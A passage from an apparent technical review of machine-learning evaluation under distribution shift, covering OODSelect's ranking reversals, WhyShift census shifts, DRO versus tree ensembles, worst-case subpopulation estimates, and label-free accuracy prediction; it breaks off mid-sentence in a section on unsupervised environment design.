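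Smaller subsets often give stronger reversals. On Terra Incognita, the correlation falls from 0.89 to −0.77 with 1,000 examples, and on the chest X-rays it reaches −0.99 with 30,000. For the 55,000 X-rays, the paper's plot shows a change from 0.86 to −0.60, but its detailed results give −0.46, the value in the table.

The rank correlations in the last column weaken some of these results, although the team concludes that they leave its findings unchanged. The findings do hold for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but on PACS and at hospital 5 the models still rank in broadly the same order on the subset as on ID data. A few outlying models can make an ordinary correlation negative while most of the others keep their places. On Terra Incognita, the ordinary correlation is −0.77 but the rank correlation is only −0.22.

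Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the co-authors, saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A negative correlation alone does not imply this. If 360 models had normally distributed scores with a correlation of −0.60, the best ID model would have only about a one-in-ten chance of coming last on the subset. Her statement fits the 30,000 X-rays with a correlation of −0.99 much better.

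### Random, hard and distant examples

Random subsets of the same sizes served as one control. Except for some very small ones, they kept clearly positive correlations, as expected.

Another control used the examples that the most models got wrong. The team reports correlations near zero for these examples and infers that OODSelect does more than collect difficult cases. The evidence is strong for the larger subsets of chest X-rays, where the correlation with 40,000 examples was −0.97 for OODSelect and +0.64 for the hardest examples. It is weak on VLCS, where the correlation with 800 examples was −0.33 for OODSelect and −0.23 for the hardest. At hospital 5, the 2,500 hardest examples reversed the ranking (−0.74), while OODSelect's 2,500 did not (+0.26). Many of the zeros for small subsets probably occur only because every model got every example wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate.

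The team also tried selecting the examples farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP. These examples often gave positive correlations and never produced the strong reversals that OODSelect found. Søgaard and colleagues also select by distance to make their adversarial splits, which is a further reason not to expect those splits to reveal changes in ranking.

The selected examples have the clearest common features on Terra Incognita, where they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the examples left out tend to show centred animals in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected images have the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set, and the shares by sex and race also differ significantly. The share of X-rays with no finding barely changes. For datasets without such records, the team asked language and vision models to describe how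 the selected examples differed. One suggestion for VLCS, whose classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic". The team calls these descriptions inconsistent.

### Would a search find a reversal anywhere?

One objection is that anyone who searches a large test set for a reversal will find one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) studied leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and found that removing a few well-chosen votes can change which models come top. But reversing a whole ranking is harder than changing the winner. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) scored robustness to changes in up to 5% of the data, where a lower score means a more fragile ranking. On one large set of votes, first place scored 0.001 and the overall order 0.993. OODSelect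 reverses a trend across hundreds of models, but it also discards far more data, from 23% to 94% of each test set in the table.

The held-out models are the best answer to the objection, because a subset that reversed the ranking only by luck should not do so for models that the search never used. This check caught a failure on Terra Incognita, where a subset of 50 examples had a correlation of +0.40 on the held-out models. In a stricter version, the team selected examples using models from some architecture families and tested them on models from others. The correlations changed in strength, but those for the chest X-rays stayed negative.

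Another answer is that the search found no large subset in PACS. The team also points out that subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, although OODSelect chose each separately. The search therefore keeps selecting the same examples, but they may not share a cause, because many unrelated quirks that all mislead strong models would produce the same overlap.

Testing on held-out models does not rule out such a mixture either, because a quirk that misleads one strong model will often mislead another. Kaplun and colleagues found images with falling curves in ordinary ID test sets too, so a search might also find a reversal on a random held-out split, where there is no shift. Running OODSelect on such a split would show how much of the effect comes from the shift, but the paper does not include this control.

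Mislabelled examples alone can reverse the ranking, as Kaplun and colleagues warn in a footnote. They filtered their images for this reason, but OODSelect has no such filter. The 250 PACS images could include many errors or ambiguous drawings. Errors are a less likely explanation for the 55,000 X-rays, because more than half would need wrong labels if the correctly labelled ones followed the usual positive trend. Fewer would be enough if the correctly labelled X-rays favoured neither strong nor weak models.

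### Whether anyone will meet the subset

The 55,000 X-rays come from real patients at one hospital, but the search picked them based on which models got them right. A doctor could not tell whether a new X-ray belongs in this subset. Pleural conditions are somewhat more common in it, but that helps little because they are common in the full set too.

A clear description would help only if it were correct. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which studies tools that search for groups a model handles badly, notes that most earlier evaluations did not check whether people's descriptions of those groups were accurate. For OODSelect, the natural check would be to collect new infrared pictures of partly hidden animals and see whether the models that perform better in-distribution again do worse on them.

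If future data resemble the full test set, the average is still the right way to estimate total errors. The subset matters if its share of the data grows, or if failures on it are especially harmful.

### Whether robust methods do better on it

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* does not compare robust training methods with ERM on the selected subsets. It recommends designing methods that improve accuracy on both the full test set and the subset. The reversal is therefore evidence about ordinary model choice, and it remains unknown whether Group DRO or any method in DomainBed would benefit.

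On these subsets, models with lower ID accuracy tend to score higher, so a robust method that loses ID accuracy may look better only because it is a weaker model. On Kaplun and colleagues' 1,000 images, models scored roughly one point higher for each point of CIFAR-10 accuracy they lost. A method that loses 3 points of ID accuracy would therefore have to gain clearly more than 3 points on these images to show robustness, because stopping ERM early could produce the same 3-point gain. On Terra Incognita, some models score near or below chance on the selected examples, so random guessing could match or beat them.

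The selection also favours any method whose mistakes differ from those of the models used in the search. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had a positive correlation on Kaplun and colleagues' images. Vision-language models used without further training also had positive correlations, of 0.62 or more, on OODSelect's subsets. The OODSelect team warns against reading this as robustness, since such models may have seen the data before. A fairer test would use both ERM and robust models to select the examples, then compare new models of each kind at equal ID accuracy. The team has released its subsets for PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, three datasets already in DomainBed.

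## Census and other tabular data from different places and years

OODSelect finds examples on which the ranking of models reverses, but it does not identify what changed. What changed is easier to investigate in tabular data such as census records, because every column has a known meaning. A researcher can check whether two places have different kinds of people, or whether similar people have different outcomes in each place.

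### Two ways in which a second state can differ

Let X be the inputs and Y the outcome. An X-shift changes how common each input is. A Y|X-shift (read "Y given X") changes the outcomes that go with the same inputs.

Suppose a model predicts whether people earn over $50,000, knowing only whether they have a degree. In one US state, half the people are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 20% of the others earn that much. The best rule is to predict a high income for graduates only, which is right for 70% of people. The numbers are invented, as are two possible versions of a second state:

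- **X-shift:** 80% of people are graduates, but each group's chance of a high income is unchanged. The rule's accuracy falls to 64%, yet no other rule does better.
- **Y|X-shift:** half the people are graduates, but only 35% of them have a high income. The rule's accuracy falls to 57.5%, and predicting a low income for everyone would be right 72.5% of the time.

Under this Y|X-shift, no single rule is best in both states. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measure the problem by relative regret, which compares the model from the first state (the source) with the best model of the same type for the second (the target):

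$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\text{target error of the source model}}{\text{lowest possible target error}}-1$$

It is zero for the X-shift here and 42.5/27.5 − 1, or 55%, for the Y|X-shift.

### Seven shifts and their causes

Liu and colleagues built the WhyShift benchmark from five datasets: three from a US census survey, one of road accidents and one of taxi rides. They compared 22 methods under seven shifts, using more than 86,000 model configurations.

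To find the cause of each drop in accuracy, they used a decomposition from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Outcomes can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution S, which favours inputs common to both. If $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's expected losses on input x with source and target outcomes, then

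$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes the outcomes, so it measures the Y|X-shift. The other two measure the X-shift. To estimate them, the researcher trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then gives most weight to inputs that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either group.

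The table shows results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. R² again measures how closely target accuracy follows source accuracy, here across all methods and settings.

| Task | Source and target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from changed outcomes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
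| Long taxi ride | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York in 2010, in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| High income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by resampling Californians by age, because Y|X-shifts dominated most of the natural cases. The benchmark's seven settings allow 169 pairs of source and target. In 87% of the pairs with a performance drop of more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues attribute over half the drop to Y|X-shifts.

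Source accuracy predicted target accuracy much less well here than in most of the image datasets that Miller and colleagues studied. It predicted best for the two shifts where changed outcomes account for the smallest share of the drop in accuracy. Among the other five shifts, R² was highest for the taxi rides, where changed outcomes account for the whole drop, so this share alone does not predict how weak the relationship will be.

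### A missing column and a misleading accuracy

Y|X-shifts are common in tabular data, probably because tables leave out things that affect the outcome. XGBoost trained in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues looked for the people on whom models trained in the two places disagreed most, and found many graduates in business, legal and teaching jobs among them. They suspected language was the cause, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Adding a column for English proficiency reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but did not significantly improve accuracy when the target was South Dakota.

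Whether a shift counts as a Y|X-shift depends on which columns the table includes. If English proficiency affects income similarly in two places but more people speak English in one of them, the difference is an X-shift when the table has a column for English proficiency and a Y|X-shift when it doesn't.

The Puerto Rico test is also a weak test of robustness because a robust method could gain accuracy merely by predicting fewer high incomes. In the data, 89.4% of people there have a low income, compared with 58.9% in California, so predicting a low income for everyone would beat the California model by 18 points in accuracy. Liu and colleagues also report the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes and would give this constant prediction only 0.47 out of 1.

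### How the DRO methods ranked

WhyShift includes five DRO methods: CVaR, χ²-DRO, the outlier-resistant DORO versions of those two, and Group DRO. All five train a small neural network. For each pair, Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each of the 22 methods and selected each method's most accurate configuration on validation data from the source.

Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive on six of the seven targets. The DRO methods were competitive on three (Hawaii, Bogotá and the older Californians) and fell behind on the other four. One of those three had the smallest share of changed outcomes among the seven targets, and the other two had two of the three largest, so the type of shift did not predict where DRO would do well. The ranking also varied a lot between targets when the task and source stayed the same, so a result for one target state is weak evidence about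 another.

The tree ensembles lost about as much accuracy as other methods between source and target, so their lead on the target may simply come from fitting the source better.

For Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also compared four rules for selecting models. Three used validation data from California and chose by average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups, or performance on the worst subgroup. These three gave similar results. The fourth used data from Puerto Rico and substantially improved both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles, so the 200 configurations included better DRO models than those selected with California data. Some of this gain may come from learning how rare high incomes are in Puerto Rico, which doesn't require robust training.

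### What happens when tree ensembles are missing

WhyShift's comparison of DRO with tree ensembles confounds the training objective with the type of model. DRO methods usually train a model by gradient descent, which does not fit the standard procedures for building trees. Earlier studies of robust training mostly compared DRO networks with ordinary networks, even though tree ensembles tend to do better on tabular data.

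*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) added the missing baseline, tree ensembles. It compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. Two attributes, usually race and sex, divided each dataset into four groups. Tree ensembles matched or beat both the robust methods and the methods designed for fairness on worst-group accuracy, with two exceptions in which the other method's lead was not statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, which minimises only an average loss, was significantly better than Group DRO and χ²-DRO on both overall and worst-group accuracy.

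A study limited to neural networks could therefore rank a DRO method first even though an ordinary model outside the study performed better on the worst group. Comparing DRO with ERM on the same network is the right way to isolate the effect of the objective, but that comparison is not enough for a hospital or a bank to choose a model.

When Gardner and colleagues selected models by CVaR instead of accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of χ²-DRO and Group DRO dropped significantly, while that of the tree ensembles hardly changed. Trees were also much faster to tune. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a CPU, about 7 seconds each, while 3,250 runs of χ²-DRO took 58 GPU-days, or 26 minutes each.

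Robust methods may have had little room to improve results for these groups. Liu and colleagues took five of the same eight datasets, trained XGBoost on the largest group defined by race and sex, and tested it on the smallest. The relative regret was small, so one good model could serve both groups nearly as well as separate models, and the best general-purpose method should perform best in such a test.

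A current comparison would also need tabular foundation models as a baseline. These models are pretrained on many tables and now compete with tree ensembles. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them under shift and found that their ID and OOD performance are related in the same way as in older tabular models. The best foundation models needed more memory and computing power than standard systems provide.

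### Predicting power use and temperature

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tests ERM and nine specialised methods on three regression datasets. Two datasets, one simulated and one real, cover the power use of cargo ships, and the third covers air temperature. The validation and test sets come from later periods than the training data, and each has an ID part and an OOD part with different winds or climates. The table gives the mean absolute error on the OOD test data, so lower is better.

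| Method | Simulated ships (kW) | Real ships (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| Group DRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| Best of the ten | 916 | 1,531 | 1.734 |
| Worst of the ten | 1,136 | 1,784 | 1.770 |

No method beat ERM by more than 3%. Group DRO was the best of the ten on temperature and the worst on real ships, though the figures for real ships varied a lot between runs.

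Kolesnikov selected models on the OOD part of the validation data, which should favour robust models. But on the real ships, ERM's error was lower on the OOD part of the validation data than on the ID part (628 against 1,002), so the shift in the validation data made the task easier. On the test data, ERM's OOD error was much higher than its ID error (1,576 against 996). Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between OOD validation error and OOD test error was only about 0.2. *Wild-Tab* tested only neural networks, so it doesn't show whether tree ensembles would have beaten all ten methods.

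### An income test with 3% worst-group accuracy

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* reports much larger differences on Adult, an older census dataset where the task is again to predict high incomes. Every education level had an equal share of the training data, while the test data kept the natural shares. The results are means over ten runs.

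| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Ordinary DRO | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with a Wasserstein ball around each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

The low figures follow mostly from the definition of the groups, which combine three racial categories with the income label itself. Three groups therefore contain only high earners and three only low earners. A model that predicts a low income for everyone scores 100% on three groups and 0% on the others, for an average of 50%, even though it is right for 76% of the people in the dataset. ERM and ordinary DRO came close to this constant prediction, since their best groups scored above 99%. The shift in education seems to matter less, since ERM's average stayed near 55% and its worst group below 10% across test sets with different education mixes.

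Ordinary DRO here guards against small changes to each person's recorded features, but the test gives a rare group, such as Black high earners (about 1% of the data), the same weight as any other. Changing features does not make such a group more common in training, and it may even blur the difference between high and low earners, which would make the majority's label a safer guess.

Group DRO had the advantage of being given the groups, as it did on the image datasets of Sagawa and colleagues. Because the groups here are defined partly by income, the label, it could raise its score just by giving high earners more weight. The paper does not include ERM with equal weight on both income classes, which would show how much of Group DRO's 48-point lead over standard ERM came from this reweighting.

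### When the real target is not the worst case

DRO can choose the wrong model even if its uncertainty set contains the real target. For example, suppose the uncertainty set is a χ²-divergence ball just large enough to include the second state with the Y|X-shift. The graduate rule has a worst-case error of 46.5% in that ball, compared with 57.7% for predicting a low income for everyone, so DRO on the error rate picks the graduate rule. In the actual second state, the graduate rule has an error of 42.5%, which is within the guarantee, but predicting a low income for everyone would have an error of only 27.5%.

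The guarantee is correct but unhelpful, because the worst case for the second rule is a state with more high earners, while the real state has fewer.

Census data show a similar mismatch. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong found that the worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained on California did not match any real target state. On the health-insurance task, Namkoong then trained tree ensembles on such a worst-case distribution. Accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy on the targets fell a lot, so whether the exercise appears successful depends on the metric. In a separate analysis of 10,000 DRO models, the type of model mattered more than the distance or radius of the uncertainty set.

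A broad ball makes most sense for someone who knows roughly how large a shift will be but not its direction. For this case, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds that favour DRO over robust satisficing, a related approach without a fixed radius. Someone who knows which columns are likely to change can restrict the uncertainty set to them. Namkoong tried this, and performance varied a lot with the choice of columns.

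Predicting from only the columns that cause the outcome is another way to build in knowledge of the shift. It works in theory if the link between causes and outcome stays the same everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found no benefit on the many tabular datasets it examined, and concluded that the datasets probably don't meet the theory's assumptions.

### Checking the shift before ranking methods

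All the useful checks need some labelled data from the target. An easy first check is to score a constant prediction, which would have immediately revealed the problem with accuracy in Puerto Rico.

The researcher next measures relative regret by training the same type of model on target data and comparing it with the source model on separate target examples. If the two do about equally well, the test contains little harmful Y|X-shift, and the ranking will mostly reflect how well each method fits data in general. With a small target sample, this check understates the shift, because a model trained on so little data will be poor and the source model will look good by comparison.

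If regret is high, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues shows how much of the drop in performance comes from different outcomes for inputs found in both places. It cannot compare outcomes for inputs found in only one place. In one of their employment examples, the training data contain only people aged 25 or under and the target is the general population. The method attributes the drop to unfamiliar inputs, such as older people, but cannot show whether inputs relate to employment differently for them.

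For a DRO method, the researcher should also compare its worst-case distribution with the target. If the worst case has more high earners than the source and the target has fewer, a poor score on the target is weak evidence about how well the method protects against its own worst case. The researcher should run the same check on the validation data, because an OOD validation set can be easier than an ID one, as in the ship data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites arguments for splitting records from several years by date. The researcher can then measure the shift from one past year to the next before choosing a method for the coming year.

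## Estimating worst-case performance from an ordinary test sample

The checks on census data all need labelled examples from the target. A hospital choosing a model for next year doesn't have these, but it usually has an ordinary labelled test sample. An analyst can use that sample to compute how badly the model would do if the mix of people in it changed in the most harmful way, without collecting a harder sample.

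### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose a measure for this. The analyst chooses attributes Z, such as age and race, and the smallest share α of the population that matters. If μ(Z) is the model's expected loss on people with attributes Z, the measure is

$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big]$$

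where $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ holds every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data and whose membership depends only on Z. This is the CVaR of the expected losses, so the earlier formula applies with μ(Z) in place of the individual losses:

$$W_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Suppose model A has error rates of 2%, 5% and 20% on three groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, while model B has an error rate of 7% on all of them. A's average error is 6.5%, so A has the lower error on a random held-out split. But on A's worst half of the population, which consists of the two smaller groups, its error rate is (0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20)/0.5 = 11%, compared with 7% for B.

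| Smallest share considered | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% | 7% |
| 90% | 7% | 7% |
| 70% | 8.4% | 7% |
| 50% | 11% | 7% |
| 30% | 15% | 7% |
| 20% or less | 20% | 7% |

B does better at every share below 90%. This reversal depends on using expected errors. If an adversary could pick out individual mistakes, the error rate in the worst half would be 13% for A and 14% for B, so A would still do better, as the theorem of Hu and colleagues requires. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) train models on a similar measure. They point out that a high observed loss can be random noise, whereas a high expected loss indicates a kind of case that the model handles badly.

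An analyst who cannot choose a subpopulation share can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share at which the model stays within that limit. With a limit of 10%, A passes only for subpopulations that make up at least 56% of the population, while B passes for subpopulations of any size. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) favours this type of measure because engineers find it easier to specify a tolerable error than the size of an uncertainty set.

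### A two-stage estimate

In real data, nobody observes μ(Z). Each person supplies one loss, and a particular combination of age, race and genes may occur only once. Fixed groups are a poor substitute. When Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, its errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. They therefore estimate the worst case as follows:

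1. Split labelled data that the model has not trained on into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a regression that predicts the model's loss from Z. Any machine-learning method will do.
3. On the other half, select the share α of examples with the highest predicted losses, and average those predictions.
4. Correct the result by adding the average difference between actual and predicted loss on the selected examples.
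5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

If the regression predicts an error rate of 9% for the selected people and their actual rate is 11%, the correction adds 2 points. The corrected estimate is essentially the actual loss of the selected examples. One half of the data is used to pick the subpopulation and the other half to score it, which avoids the selection bias of doing both on the same examples. A poor regression tends to make the estimate too low because it can pick the wrong subpopulation, and no other subpopulation of that size has a higher expected loss than the true worst one. The version Li, Namkoong and Xia published in 2021 had no correction step.

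With the correction, the estimate's error shrinks as 1/√n, and the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples. Under regularity conditions, this holds even if the regression's own error shrinks more slowly, as long as it shrinks faster than 1/∛n. Li and colleagues also derive finite-sample bounds that grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving the share α doubles them. One of these bounds depends on how well the regression predicts new losses and does not grow with the number of attributes, so Z can be a text description.

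### Models that look alike on average

On the warfarin data, evaluating worst-case performance did not change the choice of model. Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression, XGBoost and random forests on 4,788 patients, using all the patients' features as Z. Linear regression did about as well as the others even on worst-case subpopulations as small as 5% of patients, which supports using the simplest model. At 5%, however, every model's loss was up to six times its average.

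The result was different on FMoW's satellite images. Li and colleagues paired versions of CLIP, made by averaging its weights from before and after training on these images, with ordinary networks of nearly equal accuracy. They estimated worst-case performance from images taken between 2002 and 2013, then scored the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, early | Average loss, early | Loss on worst 10%, early | Accuracy, late | Average loss, late |
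|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 24% fine-tuned weights | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
| CLIP, 27% fine-tuned weights | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

The two models in each pair look the same on the early averages, but the one with the lower worst-case loss did better later. A third comparison shows the same pattern. A CLIP model with 40% fine-tuned weights and a DenseNet trained with ERM both had 61% accuracy and a loss of 2.78 on the early images. On late images from Africa, the CLIP model had 38% accuracy and a loss of 3.08, while the DenseNet had 33% accuracy and a loss of 5.41.

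The losses probably exaggerate the difference. In the DenseNet comparison, Li and colleagues adjusted CLIP's confidence until its average loss rose from 1.6 to 2.78. They meant this as a handicap, but it seems to have made CLIP's probabilities more even, which limits how large its losses can get. A model that gave all 62 classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image. That is lower than the worst-case losses of ResNet-18 and VGG-11, so part of their problem is overconfidence, which recalibration might fix. The later accuracy gaps of 3 to 5 points are better evidence that CLIP copes with the shift. Li and colleagues leave a full study of worst-case error rates to future work.

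The experiment also includes a DenseNet trained with IRM. Its average loss was lower than the ERM version's on both early images (2.44 against 2.78) and late ones (2.94 against 3.50), but its accuracy was 2 points lower on both. The choice of metric changed which method ranked first, but the shift did not.

### Letting only part of the distribution change

The worst subpopulation can differ from the original in ways that the analyst has no reason to expect. Suppose a hospital wants to know what happens if its doctors order more tests. The worst case may contain more tests but also many more elderly patients. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the analyst declare some variables fixed (F) and others changeable (C). The subpopulation must then include the same share α of people at every value of F, which gives

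$$R_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(C,F)-\eta,\,0)\,\big|\,F\big]\Big\}\Big]$$

The method finds the worst share within each type of patient and averages over the original mix of types. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and doctors test half of each group. The model's error rate is 2% for untested young patients, 6% for tested young patients, 10% for untested old patients and 14% for tested old patients. If both the age mix and the share tested may change, the worst half is all the old patients, with an error rate of 12%. If the age mix is fixed, the worst half is all the tested patients, with an error rate of 10%.

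Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of a lab test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of emergency patients at the hospital that supplied the data, and for 23% at another hospital with similar patients. In a sample of 10,000 patients from the original hospital, the worst case at a share of 39% also had a testing rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy in that worst case was close to its actual accuracy at the other hospital, which lay well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only one other hospital, and the analysts had to know its testing rate to choose the share.

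They also compared this model with one trained to withstand changes in test ordering. The robust model was more accurate in the worst case and its lead grew as the share shrank, but the difference was significant only at shares of 10% or less. At smaller shares, testing in the worst case was less closely tied to sepsis, so the ordinary model is likely to do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

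Accuracy is a weak metric for this task because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. With disease status fixed, a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be about 98% accurate in every worst case, so it would look perfectly stable.

Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind this estimator wrongly treats the cut-off η as a separate quantity to estimate. The practical effect may be small, because the correct η minimises the formula and a slightly wrong one hardly changes the result.

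### What reweighting leaves out

Both measures only reweight the sample, as f-divergence DRO does. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency-department data therefore cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that an emergency department never sees. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) also allow the examples themselves to be altered. They look for the smallest change to the data that raises the loss to a set level. This covers corrupted inputs, but the analyst must decide which alterations count as small.

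The way people produce or record data can also change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested cases where both this and the population changed. Reproducing both changes generally gave better performance estimates than reweighting alone.

The choice of attributes matters just as much. The earlier rule that predicts high incomes for graduates only has an error rate of 42.5% in the second state with the Y|X-shift. If Z records only whether people have a degree, the worst-case error estimated from the original state never exceeds 40%, the rate among graduates, so it is too low for the second state at every share. At a share of 60%, adding income to Z raises the estimate to 50%, which is above the second state's error rate. But degree and income together determine which predictions are wrong, so the measure again ranks models by their ordinary error.

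Choosing the share is also a judgement, and in the three-group example it determines whether A or B wins. Li and colleagues suggest basing the share on the size of a known small group. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over gives a share of 5%. Very small shares need a lot of data, since 1% of a 10,000-person sample is only 100 people. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the regression may also smooth over rare regions with high losses, which would underestimate the worst case.

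For linear models, the *DRO* library of Liu and colleagues can compute the worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein or f-divergence ball, so that an analyst can check whether that distribution is plausible. A second diagnostic in the library uses the training sample to estimate the loss on new data, correcting for the model having been fitted to that sample. It assumes that the new data come from the same distribution, so it does not measure robustness to a shift.

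### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on the target when the analyst has inputs from it but no labels. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is one of the simplest. If a model is right on 90% of labelled validation examples, ATC sets a confidence threshold that 90% of them exceed. If 75% of the target examples exceed that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Other methods use how often different models agree. COT and its variant COTT compare the labels a model predicts on the target with the true labels in the validation data.

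*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance for three of the methods, and how many of the ten had a correlation above 0.7.

| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
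| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| FMoW | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. More than half of the methods exceeded 0.7 on two of the four corruption datasets, but on only two of the other 25. Earlier papers had mostly tested on corruptions, not on the natural shifts where these methods tend to fail.

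Performance was hardest to estimate on the worst groups. Yu and colleagues suggest that models trained with ERM are confidently wrong on these groups, for instance when they classify blond men as dark-haired. COTT's strongly negative results probably have another cause. CelebA's worst group contains only blond people, so a perfect model would label everyone blond. Those labels would differ greatly from the mix in the validation data, and COTT treats that difference as a sign of failure.

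*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes poor estimates to relying on the model under test for all the evidence, and adds a foundation model as a second source. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, because a single adjustment misjudges rare classes. They report 43% lower estimation error on real-world classification tasks. Adjusting by class would still not separate groups within a class, such as blond men and blond women.

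The ten methods in ODP-Bench do not include the natural baseline of ranking models by their ordinary validation accuracy. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) makes this comparison on 44 chest X-ray models. Its score needs no target data and measures whether a model's outputs differ less between two X-rays of the same patient than between X-rays of different patients. The score's average rank correlation with performance on other X-ray collections was 0.72, compared with 0.38 for ATC and 0.32 for an agreement method. But on three of the four collections, the models' ordinary scores on the original data predicted performance at least as well as the STAMP score did.

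No method that uses only inputs can detect a change in outcomes. In the income example, the Y|X-shift leaves the share of graduates unchanged, so such a method would predict no drop in accuracy.

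## Agents tested on hand-designed levels and on their own worst levels

Researchers who train agents in a simulator can generate as many test situations as they like and immediately see whether the agent succeeds. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and each situation, such as one maze layout, is called a level. Domain randomisation, the simplest training method and the counterpart of ERM, draws levels at random and maximises the average reward.

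### How an adversary chooses training levels

Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces the random draw with an adversary that picks new training levels in response to the agent's performance. An adversary that looked for the lowest reward would often pick mazes with no route to the goal, which teach the agent nothing. Most methods therefore look for high regret. If a policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, its regret on level θ is

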